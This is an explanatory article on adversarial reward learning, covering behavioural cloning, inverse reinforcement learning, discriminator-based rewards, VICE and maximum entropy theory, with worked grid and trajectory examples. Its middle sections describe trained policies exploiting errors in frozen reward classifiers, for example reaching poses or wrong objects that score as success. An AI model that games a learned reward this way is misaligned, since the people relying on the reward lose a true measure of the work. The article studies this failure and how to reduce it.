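# Adversarial reward learning with the policy's own behaviour as negative examples

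## Learning a reward by comparing expert behaviour with other behaviour

Adversarial reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that learn a reward function from recorded examples of good behaviour. A reward function gives behaviour a numerical score, which an agent is trained to maximise. In these methods, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's recorded behaviour from other behaviour, and the agent receives more reward when the discriminator rates its behaviour as more expert-like. The other behaviour comes from the agent being trained, so the comparison set changes as the agent changes. Researchers developed the methods on simulated bodies and robots, and have more recently applied them to language models.

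### States, actions and rewards

For a robot arm that has to put a mug on a coaster, the *state* at each moment consists of the arm's joint angles, the positions of the mug and coaster, and whether the gripper is closed. The robot takes an *action*, such as a small motor command, which leads to a new state, partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state, and in practice it is usually a neural network. A *reward* is a number attached to a state and an action, for instance 1 for every time step the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

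A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert doing the task, stored as a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The expert is often a person steering the robot with a joystick or keyboard, but it can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

The mug reward is harder to write than it looks. To compute it, the robot has to determine from camera images whether the mug is on the coaster, and a beginner that never gets the mug there receives only zeros and has nothing to learn from. If the designer rewards closeness instead, a robot that holds the mug a centimetre above the coaster forever scores nearly as well as one that puts it down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even pushing a peg into a hole, with camera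 pixels as input, takes a non-trivial reward function, and that most real tasks need a far more complex one. Demonstrations can be much easier to obtain. Car makers, for example, can learn from the way their customers drive.

### Copying the expert, and how small errors grow

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them, which requires no reward and no practice by the robot. *Behavioural cloning* treats the demonstrations as a supervised-learning dataset, with the state as input and the expert's action as the target output. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a.

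Cloning is weak because the dataset holds only states the expert reached. Suppose the cloned policy grips the mug a few millimetres too far left. No demonstration shows a mug held like that, so the network extrapolates. Its next action is probably a little worse, and the state after that is even less like the demonstrations. Santana lists limited network capacity, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, unpredictable physics, and the demonstrators' own hesitations and overshoots as possible causes of the first error.

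Ross and colleagues published a theorem in 2011 that bounds the rate of this growth, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) restate it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. If the policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts T steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes is a constant plus T²ε. The T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the bound allows a mistake at every step. This is a worst case, and a cloned policy can do much better in an environment where mistakes are easy to recover from. Still, Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

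One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert label the states it reaches with the correct actions. The DAgger algorithm does this, which reduces the growing term in the bound to Tε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. With the numbers above, that term equals one mistake. DAgger requires an expert to be available throughout training.

A learned reward can also help a robot recover from mistakes such as a bad grip, because it scores the robot's actions and so lets it learn through practice. Stanford University's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* report a 2023 robot experiment with 50 demonstrations. Direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time, while reinforcement learning with a learned classifier as the reward succeeded 62% of the time. The second policy also benefited from practice, so the gap does not isolate the reward's contribution, although this kind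 of practice requires some reward.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They immediately met a difficulty they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

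In the extreme case, the robot gets a constant reward of 1 per step whatever it does. If its behaviour also cannot change the episode's length, every policy earns the same return. Every policy is therefore optimal under that reward, including the expert's and one that throws the mug.

Ambiguity is more harmful in more realistic cases. Suppose the coaster lay 30 centimetres from the table's left edge in every demonstration. A reward for "mug on coaster" and a reward for "mug 30 centimetres from the edge" would explain the recordings equally well, and would differ only when somebody moved the coaster. Gleave and Toyer separate two kinds of difference between rewards. Some, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never change which policy is optimal and can be ignored. Others do change it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration contains. The ambiguity is not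 just due to a shortage of data, because Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that it remains "even under the presence of perfect information about optimal behavior".

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For the mug, the features might be its tilt, its speed and its distance from the coaster. The return is then the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals, so a policy whose expected totals equal the expert's earns the same expected return, whatever the weights are. The paper's algorithm may never recover the true reward, but it finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward. This is enough if the goal is only to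 get the mug onto the coaster, but not if the same reward will be given to a different robot in a different kitchen.

### The occupancy measure

Matching a handful of features requires somebody to choose them. A more general target is everything the expert does, counted by how often the expert does it. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is that count, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γ^t P(state at time t is s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

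A two-state example shows how this works. The mug is either in the robot's gripper or on the coaster. When the mug is in the gripper, the robot can *lower* it onto the coaster, which always succeeds, or *hold* it for another step. Once on the coaster, the mug *rests* there permanently. Every episode starts with the mug in the gripper, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. At each step with the mug in the gripper, the expert lowers it with probability 3/4, while a novice policy does so with probability 1/4.

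The expert still has the mug in the gripper at time t with probability (1/4)^t, so its discounted count for that state is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The novice's count is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The discount weights over all time steps sum to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so each one's count for the coaster state is 5 minus its count for the gripper state.

| State and action | Expert's occupancy | Novice's occupancy | Expert's share | Novice's share |
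|---|---|---|---|---|
| In gripper, lower | 0.9375 | 0.625 | 18.75% | 12.5% |
| In gripper, hold | 0.3125 | 1.875 | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| On coaster, rest | 3.75 | 2.5 | 75% | 50% |

A policy's expected return under any reward is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward. A reward of 1 per step on the coaster gives the expert a return of 3.75 and the novice 2.5. A constant reward of 1 gives both a return of 5, which is an example of the ambiguity described earlier.

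The policy can also be recovered from the table, since dividing 0.9375 by 1.25 gives the expert's probability of 3/4. Ho and Ermon build on a known theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. So an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure behaves like the expert, and nobody has to work out the expert's reward. But real demonstrations are a finite sample, which in a large environment leaves out almost every state-action pair, and an agent that matched the sample exactly could never use the missing pairs. Imitation therefore needs a less strict comparison that generalizes from recorded states to similar ones, which a neural-network classifier can provide.

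### What the classifier measures

Draw equally many state-action pairs from the expert and from some other source. The expert's pairs are the *positive examples* and the others the *negative examples*. Write p(x) for how frequent a pair x is among the expert's samples, and q(x) for how frequent it is among the others. The discriminator outputs D(x), its estimated probability that x came from the expert. The usual training objective adds log D(x) for every expert sample and log(1 − D(x)) for every other sample, and training makes the total as large as possible. A pair x contributes, on average and up to a constant factor,

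p log D + q log(1 − D).

The slope of this expression in D is p/D − q/(1 − D). It is zero when p(1 − D) = qD, and solving for D gives the maximum:

D = p/(p + q).

The odds D/(1 − D) are then p/q, and taking logarithms,

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q).

So the best possible discriminator measures the ratio of two frequencies without estimating either one separately. With k times as many negatives as positives, every log-odds value drops by log k. A trained network only approximates this ratio. Where neither source supplied samples, the ratio is zero over zero, and the data don't determine the network's output.

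For the mug, with the novice's behaviour as negatives, D is 0.6 for lowering and for resting, and 1/7 for holding. The log-ratios are about +0.41 for lowering and for resting, and −1.79 for holding. Using them as a reward pushes the novice to lower the mug sooner, which is the right change, without requiring a hand-written reward formula.

Holding scores badly only because the novice does it six times as often as the expert. The expert also holds a quarter of the time when the mug is in the gripper. A negative example is a sample the discriminator learns to tell apart from the positives, whether or not the behaviour is bad. If this reward is kept fixed and a policy is fully trained on it, the best policy never holds, even though the expert sometimes does. Fresh negatives from that policy would contain no holding, so a retrained discriminator would treat holding as a sure sign of the expert,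 and the reward for holding would change from negative to positive. A log-ratio compares the expert with one particular policy, so it goes out of date when that policy changes.

### Generative adversarial networks and the methods of 2016

A *generative adversarial network*, a technique from 2014 that became known for producing images, keeps its classifier up to date by retraining it as the generator changes. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the classifier learns to separate its latest images from real photographs. The generator's parameters are then adjusted to raise the classifier's estimate that its images are real, and the two steps repeat. Because the classifier trains on the latest images, it can learn to detect new flaws and stop penalizing the generator for flaws that have disappeared. Ideally, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the photographs,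 so that p equals q everywhere, D is 1/2 for every image, and the classifier can't tell the two apart. Adversarial training can be unstable, according to Stanford University's slides.

Inverse reinforcement learning had meanwhile developed separately. Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000 worked on simple problems, and Abbeel and Ng's of 2004 matched features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) then addressed the ambiguity by applying a principle from statistics, which was to choose the most random distribution over behaviour that fits the data. Many algorithms in this line had to solve a reinforcement-learning problem in an inner loop as they adjusted the reward, and Ho and Ermon criticised the extreme amount of computation this required. Their own 2016 method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), used a policy as the generator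 and state-action pairs instead of images, and trained the policy and discriminator together. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning followed in 2017 and also aimed to learn a reward that would remain useful after training.

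## Why random or fixed negative examples fail in large state spaces

Retraining a discriminator throughout training takes computation and can be unstable, so many roboticists start with a simpler method, a *success classifier* that is trained only once. For the mug task, a person photographs the mug on the coaster, collects other pictures of the table as negatives, and trains the classifier to separate the two sets. The robot then practises with the frozen classifier's output as its reward. This method needs only pictures, so nobody has to steer the arm through a demonstration.

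A finite set of negative examples leaves most of a large state space unlabelled, and the classifier's output is unreliable there. This is the *coverage problem*. Wrong outputs do little harm when the classifier only sorts images from the dataset it was built on, but they do much more harm once a policy trains to maximise the output.

### How training ends in the classifier's errors

At first the policy moves the arm more or less at random, and the classifier scores each camera image. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that preceded high scores more probable, so the policy reaches high-scoring images more often, including images unlike anything in the training set. Some of these score high only because nothing in training pushed their scores down. Because the classifier is frozen, it keeps giving them the same wrong scores however often the policy reaches them. If one of these images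 is easier to reach than the real goal, the policy learns to reach it instead, and the recorded reward rises even though the mug never gets to the coaster.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe this failure in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* and conclude that a fixed classifier can avoid it only if the negatives cover the entire state space. Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*. A reward model trained on videos gave a high value to an image in which the arm had the right final pose but had not picked up the cube. They note that agents tend to find such errors because moving an arm into a pose is much easier than lifting an object.

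An error that the policy can never reach is harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of language-model training with faulty automatic checkers, makes the same distinction between reachable and unreachable errors for text.

Even a small task has far too many states to label. Suppose 12 variables describe the scene: seven joint angles, the opening of the gripper, two coordinates for the mug and two for the coaster. If each variable takes only ten values, there are 10^12 cells, even though this locates the mug only to about the nearest 10 centimetres on a metre-wide table. A robot taking one picture per second would need about 32,000 years to photograph each cell once. A million random negatives would cover at most one cell in a million.

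The count overstates the problem in one respect, because a neural network generalizes, so a negative example in one cell usually lowers the scores of similar cells. But generalization also raises the scores of states that merely look like the goal. Random movement also samples the cells unevenly. An arm that moves at random seldom touches the mug, so most of its negatives show the mug where it started, and very few show the near misses that a half-trained policy will produce.

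### A grid with one hundred cells

A toy classifier makes the mechanism easy to follow. Take a grid of 100 cells with the goal in one of them, and let the classifier simply count the samples in each cell:

D = (positives + 1) / (positives + negatives + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a cell with no examples a score of one half. There are 10 goal examples, all in the goal cell, and 20 random negatives, none of which happens to land there. The negatives land in about 18 different cells, so about 81 cells have no examples of either kind.

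| Cell | Positives | Negatives | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, before any visit | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Cell with no samples | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cell with one random negative | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Formerly empty cell after 8 visits by the policy | 0 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Goal after 10 visits by the policy | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

The goal has the highest score, so a policy with access to the whole table would go straight there. During training, though, a policy receives scores only for the cells it enters. Until it finds the goal, the highest score it has received is 0.50, and it settles in one of the 81 empty cells. A frozen classifier keeps those scores fixed, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to leave.

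When the policy's own visits count as negatives, the score of its preferred cell drops to 0.10 after 8 visits, below every other cell on the grid, and the policy moves on. The next empty cell's score falls in the same way, and eventually the policy enters the goal cell, which scores 0.92. Eight negatives were enough because they all fell in the cell where the policy was. Random sampling would need about 800 draws to put 8 in that cell, and about 8 trillion in the space of 10^12 cells.

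The method causes a problem once the policy succeeds. Visits to the goal also count as negatives, and ten of them cut its score to 0.50. An eleventh lowers it to 0.48, slightly below the score of an unvisited cell. A score of 0.50 is expected where the policy matches the expert, since the ideal discriminator also gives 1/2 there. But the goal no longer stands out, and if negatives keep accumulating while the positives stay at 10, the reward starts to push the policy away from success. Drawing equal numbers of positives and negatives for each update keeps the score from falling below one half. Other remedies change which policy samples become negatives.

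### What random negatives can do with enough samples

Random negatives work in the small grid if there are enough of them. With 10,000 spread evenly, each cell receives about 100. An ordinary cell then scores 1/102, or about 0.01, while the goal scores 11/112, or about 0.10. No empty cells remain for the policy to settle in, so the goal has the highest score. Matching this density in the 12-variable space would take 10^14 samples.

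The general result comes from *noise-contrastive estimation*, a statistical method that Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced in *Noise-contrastive estimation*. It learns a probability density by training a classifier to separate real data from artificial noise with a known distribution. The log-odds again estimate log(p/q), with p now the density of the data and q that of the noise. If the noise is uniform, q(x) is the same everywhere, so

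log-odds = log p(x) + constant.

So a classifier with unlimited uniform negatives recovers the expert's log density, up to a number that doesn't depend on x.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved the underlying theorem in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*. The theorem assumes infinite data, a classifier that can represent any function, and noise that has nonzero probability wherever the data does. Noise that covers only negative numbers, for example, can't be used to learn a density over positive numbers. They list uniform noise as suitable if it covers the data, and they show that the choice of noise matters less as ν, the number of noise samples per data sample, grows. Random negatives therefore fail because the number of samples is finite.

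When samples are limited, the same paper advises using noise that resembles the data in some respect. If the two differ too much, the classification may be so easy that the classifier learns little about the data's structure. If the noise has exactly the data's distribution and the model is already normalized, the squared error with ν noise samples per data sample is 1 + 1/ν times the theoretical minimum, which is only twice the minimum for ν = 1 and 1.1 times for ν = 10.

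### Negatives that are too easy to tell apart

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) studied the case where noise is easy to tell from data in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They measured the gap between the data density p and the noise density q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. Using natural logarithms gives the value in nats. Classifiers typically estimated the ratio p/q accurately when the gap was below about 20 nats. Above that, their estimates were often severely wrong, even when they told the two sets of samples apart almost perfectly. Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem.

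If the goal occupies one cell and the noise is spread uniformly over N cells, the gap is log N. This is 4.6 nats for the 100-cell grid and 27.6 for the 12-variable space. The 20-nat figure is an empirical rule of thumb from other problems, but the grid falls below it and the 12-variable space above it.

Random or fixed negatives fail in large state spaces because the training loss is almost zero well before the classifier's output is correct. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the correct log-odds at the goal in the large space are 27.6. A classifier that outputs 10 there already has a loss of only about 0.00005 on a goal example, so raising the output to 27.6 would barely reduce the loss. The gap is irrelevant for classifying images but serious for a reward, because the policy learns from differences in the output. A classifier that only has to separate finished tasks from random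 arm movements can use the arm's final pose, or whether any object is near the coaster, and need not score a mug on the coaster above a mug held just over it.

More data helps little. In one test, Rhodes and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from each of two bell curves, one with a standard deviation of one millionth and the other with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier had the correct form and a single parameter, and a grid search found the best value for the sample, so the error could not have come from the model or the optimiser. The estimate was still far off. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

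Their remedy is to put intermediate distributions between the data and the noise, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. In the 12-variable space, one could let three variables vary at random while the other nine keep their goal values, then let six vary, then nine, then all twelve. Each set of states is 1,000 times as large as the one before, a manageable gap of 6.9 nats, and the four ratios multiply to 10^12. The method requires artificial mixtures of data and noise, and a robot may have no way to produce the corresponding states. A policy that starts out random and gradually approaches the expert passes through something like these intermediate distributions by itself. The resemblance is loose, though, because adversarial training compares the expert with the policy's recent behaviour and doesn't multiply the ratios along the whole chain.

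*Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants* (Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski, 2023) also shows that noise far from the data increases error, in this case when estimating the number that makes a density sum to one. For a standard family of distributions, under a condition on its curvature, the error grows at least exponentially with the distance between the noise's parameters and the data's. A suitable path of intermediate distributions reduces this to polynomial growth.

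Badly chosen noise also makes optimisation harder. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2021) shows that it can make the loss almost flat. When the data and noise are Gaussians of equal variance, the slope and curvature of the loss can shrink exponentially as their means move apart, so standard methods need exponentially many steps. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues prove in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (2022) that even if Gaussian noise has the same mean and covariance as the data, the problem's conditioning can still worsen exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for very simple data.

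Closer negatives are not always better. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) found in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that the best noise generally differs from the data. For example, the best Gaussian noise for estimating a Gaussian's variance from equal numbers of data and noise samples has 3.84 times the data's variance. So a policy that behaves exactly like the expert is not the ideal source of negatives for estimation. All of these results concern the accuracy of a density estimate with fixed noise. They don't cover the added difficulty of a policy that searches for the estimate's errors.

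### VICE: goal pictures against the policy's states

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) brought policy negatives to success classifiers in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, or VICE. The positives are examples of the desired outcome, such as pictures of the mug on the coaster. The negatives are the states that the policy visits. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
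2. Train the discriminator to separate the goal examples from these records.
3. Update the policy to earn more of the resulting reward.

VICE treats success as an event with a probability in each state, and the designer chooses whether the event should happen at every time step or at least once in an episode. The discriminator is D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where f is a learned function of state and action and π is the policy's probability of the action. Fu and colleagues took this form from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. If training converges, f equals the log-probability of the event.

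They compared VICE with a frozen classifier trained on the same goal examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. In the Maze task a point had to get through a small maze, in Ant a simulated four-legged body had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away, and in Pusher a simulated arm had to push a cylinder to a target. Maze and Pusher used camera images. Another policy received the true success signal, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, so lower is better. The first number in each pair is for success at every step, and the second is for success at least once.

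| Task | Goal examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 / 3.93 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 1.61 / 1.01 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

With the frozen classifier, the ant ended up on average about as far from the goal as it had started, or farther. In the maze, where only the position of a point matters, the frozen classifier did reasonably well, and VICE's advantage was small compared with the spread between trials. The coverage problem would produce this pattern, because random movement can cover a small maze but not the positions of a body with many joints. This pattern also suggests that how many things can vary in the scene matters more than the number of pixels.

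Some of the gain may come from something other than better coverage. VICE also beat the true success signal on Ant and Pusher, and a correct signal has no errors for a policy to exploit. Fu and colleagues attribute this result to the shape of the learned reward, which rises as the policy approaches the goal, while the true signal is zero until the policy reaches it. Besides using different negatives, VICE differs from the frozen classifier by including the policy's action probabilities in its discriminator. The experiment shows that the whole method works better, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes.

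### Adding human labels

VICE had two drawbacks for real robots. It needed millions of practice steps because it used only fresh samples from the current policy, and it needed many goal pictures, sometimes several thousand. With few pictures, the discriminator can memorise them and may then give a low score to a new picture of a perfectly placed mug. Singh, Yang and colleagues addressed both drawbacks with VICE-RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries).

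To reduce the amount of practice it needs, the robot keeps all its past experience in a *replay buffer*. The algorithm draws the discriminator's negative examples from this buffer, so they come from a mixture of earlier policies. Because the goal pictures contain no actions, the algorithm samples actions for them from the current policy.

To reduce the number of goal pictures it needs, the robot asks a person at fixed intervals whether the highest-scoring state since the last query is a success. If it is, the robot adds the picture to the positives; otherwise it adds nothing, because VICE already uses every state in the buffer as a negative. Active learning more commonly queries the examples the classifier is least certain about, but Singh and colleagues got poor results with that approach. The policy is trained to reach high-scoring states, so the harmful errors are states that score high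 but aren't successes.

On the grid, adding confirmed successes as positives partly offsets the drop in the goal's score caused by policy negatives. After ten visits to the goal, its score was 0.50. If a person confirms five of those visits as successes, the goal has 15 positives and 10 negatives, and its score rises to 16/27, or about 0.59.

The robot trials used a seven-jointed arm and 84-by-84-pixel camera images, with no joint angles or other sensor readings. Each task started with 80 images of successful outcomes. The arm had to push a mug fully onto a coaster, drape a cloth smoothly over a box, or insert a book into any free slot on a shelf. The percentages are the trained policy's success rates over 10 trials.

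| Task | Practice | Queries | VICE-RAQ | VICE alone | Queries without VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Draping | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed on every task, which strongly supports correcting the reward during practice. The best way to correct it is less clear. Either kind of correction was enough for the cloth task. On the book task, human answers alone produced no successes, perhaps because 75 labels cover so few of the 19,000 states visited, but with policy negatives the robot succeeded 60% of the time.

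VICE's 0% on pushing shows that negatives from the policy are not enough to make a good reward. They can lower scores where the policy goes, but they add no information about what success looks like. Singh and colleagues read the result as evidence that the queries help, but it doesn't show why VICE failed without them. The discriminator may have memorised the 80 pictures, or pictures of correctly placed mugs may have entered the buffer as negatives. The pushing run was also by far the shortest, at 6,200 steps.

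The 0% may also be partly bad luck, since ten trials of one finished policy can't show how much results vary between training runs. On the simulated door-opening task, VICE alone succeeded in some runs and failed in others, as did queries alone, while VICE-RAQ came close to 100%. In a simulated version of the same mug task, VICE succeeded in all five training runs with just 10 goal images. Those runs were presumably much longer than the robot's, because the methods that used human labels requested one only every 25,000 steps.

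### Success classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Robot researchers still use fixed success classifiers, though they put more work into the negatives. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots by physically guiding them, trains its classifier on about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task, then freezes it before reinforcement learning begins. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or in the wrong slot. Someone who can predict how the policy will fail can cover the important part of the state space this way, at least for a narrow task. *Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a binary classifier, trained on labelled images from remotely controlled grasps.

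Other methods correct the classifier during training. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that a classifier with 95% precision after its initial training can still produce many false positives and false negatives during practice. A common response is to collect more data with a random policy and add hand-written rules, which the paper finds laborious and hard to scale. Its own system retrains the classifier whenever corrected labels arrive. These labels record whether the task succeeded, so a successful state need not become a negative example just because the policy reached it. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, includes VICE as an alternative to an ordinary binary classifier.

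A newer approach is to train one large reward model on many tasks and robots, in the hope that broad data will solve the coverage problem. *Robometer* (2026) introduced such a model and found that an earlier one, RoboReward, often gave the top score when the robot was handling the wrong object. Robometer has a similar weakness. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robot policies on a drawer task with Robometer as the reward. Before this training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and acted on the wrong object 14.1% of the time. Both rates rose in all five runs from that starting point. Five runs with the simulator's true success signal improved success at least as much and left the wrong-object rate unchanged. On this task, Robometer's test for success accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures and only 73% of the real successes. Three runs with RoboReward as the reward produced the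 same pattern. Large and varied training data had evidently not removed errors that a policy could reach.

Some recent systems take negatives from the policy more selectively than VICE. Biza and colleagues use only the last frames of failed episodes, so their method needs a separate way to recognise failure. On real robots, they use existing vision models for this. In simulation, the method learned to pick up a cube in two environments and to move a can in all four runs of each task, but learned to stack blocks in only one run of four. VICE, GAIL and a frozen reward model generally learned only one of the two cube tasks. So did a version that kept training on new data without the failed endings as negatives, which suggests that updating the reward model is not enough by itself. The comparison somewhat favours Biza and colleagues, because their method uses the success signal to identify failed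 episodes, and they had to adapt the older methods to videos without recorded actions.

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to predict how far a task has progressed, and then trains its predictions on images from the policy towards 90% of their current value. Across six simulated tasks, this correction helped most on difficult ones such as opening a door and hammering. On the easy task of reaching for a point, the policy became good early, but its return then declined more than it did without the correction. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the correction had begun to penalise behaviour already close to the expert's.

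## Why maximum entropy theory calls for samples from the policy

The robot experiments support taking negatives from the policy, but they don't provide a theoretical reason to do so. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning provides one because it fits a reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, and the gradient used for this fit contains a negative term. In a large state space, the practical way to estimate this term is to sample from a policy trained on the current reward.

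### A probability for every trajectory

A *trajectory* τ is a whole sequence of states and actions, such as one complete attempt to put the mug on the coaster. Write R(τ) for its total reward. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the expert produces trajectories with probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

The *normalising constant* Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely. The model can therefore fit an expert who occasionally makes mistakes, as long as mistakes that greatly reduce the reward are rare.

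The exponential follows from the maximum entropy principle. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the most random distribution that matches the demonstrations' average features has this exponential form. Gleave and Toyer note that this justification no longer holds when a neural network computes the reward. Maximum likelihood still applies, though, and they report that it appears to work well in practice.

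The formula is exact only if each action always has the same outcome. Gleave and Toyer give an example of the error that arises otherwise. An agent can take a long, safe route to a state worth 1, or a shortcut that leads there half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, but if the formula multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of its reward, a failed shortcut gets a weight of ½ × exp(−100), which is practically zero. The model treats the good outcome as one the agent can choose in exchange for a reduction in reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and with strong enough discounting it makes the shortcut more likely than the safe route. *Maximum causal entropy*, a later version of the theory, avoids this mistake by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Text generation doesn't have the problem because the next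 state is always the text so far plus the chosen token (a word or piece of a word), as Sun and van der Schaar point out.

### Where the negative term comes from

The log-probability of one demonstration is

log p(τ) = R(τ) − log Z.

Raising the demonstration's reward increases R(τ), but it also increases Z, which includes every trajectory. To see by how much, differentiate log Z with respect to the reward's parameters:

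∇ log Z = (1/Z) × Σ exp(R(τ)) ∇R(τ) = Σ p(τ) ∇R(τ).

This is the average of ∇R(τ) over trajectories drawn from the model itself. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

E_expert[∇R] − E_model[∇R],

where E stands for an average over the trajectories of the expert or the model. Following this gradient raises the reward of each trajectory in proportion to how often the expert produces it, and lowers it in proportion to how often the model does. The second average supplies the negative examples. They are whatever the current reward makes likely, good behaviour included, and they cancel the positive examples once the model matches the expert.

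### An example with three trajectories

Suppose the robot has only three possible trajectories, A, B and C, which the expert produces with frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Each trajectory has its own adjustable reward, starting at 0, so the model begins with a probability of 1/3 for each. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.333 = 0.467 for A and 0.1 − 0.333 = −0.233 for B and C. One update with a step size of 1 makes these numbers the new rewards. Their exponentials are 1.59, 0.79 and 0.79, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

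The next update is smaller, because A's probability is now closer to 0.8. Updates stop when the probabilities reach 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. exp(R) is then eight times as large for A as for B, so their rewards differ by ln 8, or 2.08. The table compares this process with one that uses the same gradient but always samples its negatives from a uniform distribution.

| Updates | Gap, negatives from the model | Probability of A | Gap, uniform negatives | Probability of A |
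|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.68 | 2.10 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 7.00 | 0.998 |

With uniform negatives, the gap grows by 0.70 at every update. It passes the right value at the third update and keeps growing without limit, because A's share of the negatives stays at 1/3 no matter how high its reward gets.

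A policy that always took the highest-scoring trajectory would be no better as a source of negatives. After the first update it would produce only A, the gradient for A would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the gap would shrink from 0.70 to 0.40 when it should be growing. The policy has to keep some randomness, and the theory specifies how much. For any policy with trajectory distribution q,

expected reward + entropy of q = log Z − KL(q, p),

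where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when q equals p. So a policy trained to maximise its reward plus its entropy ends up sampling from the model exactly.

### When the sum over trajectories is too large

Some problems are small enough that the negative term can be computed without samples. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers on Pittsburgh's road network, which has more than 300,000 road segments. They could not list every path, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up at each segment the weights of all the ways to continue. It then works forwards to find how often the model's routes use each segment. The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the real route's distance on 53% of test trips, against 43% for a model that assumed drivers take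 the fastest route.

This calculation needs a complete list of states and a map of where each action leads. Neither is available for a robot arm touching a mug. For language models the next state is known, but the sum is still infeasible to compute, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^510 possible answers of 100 tokens.

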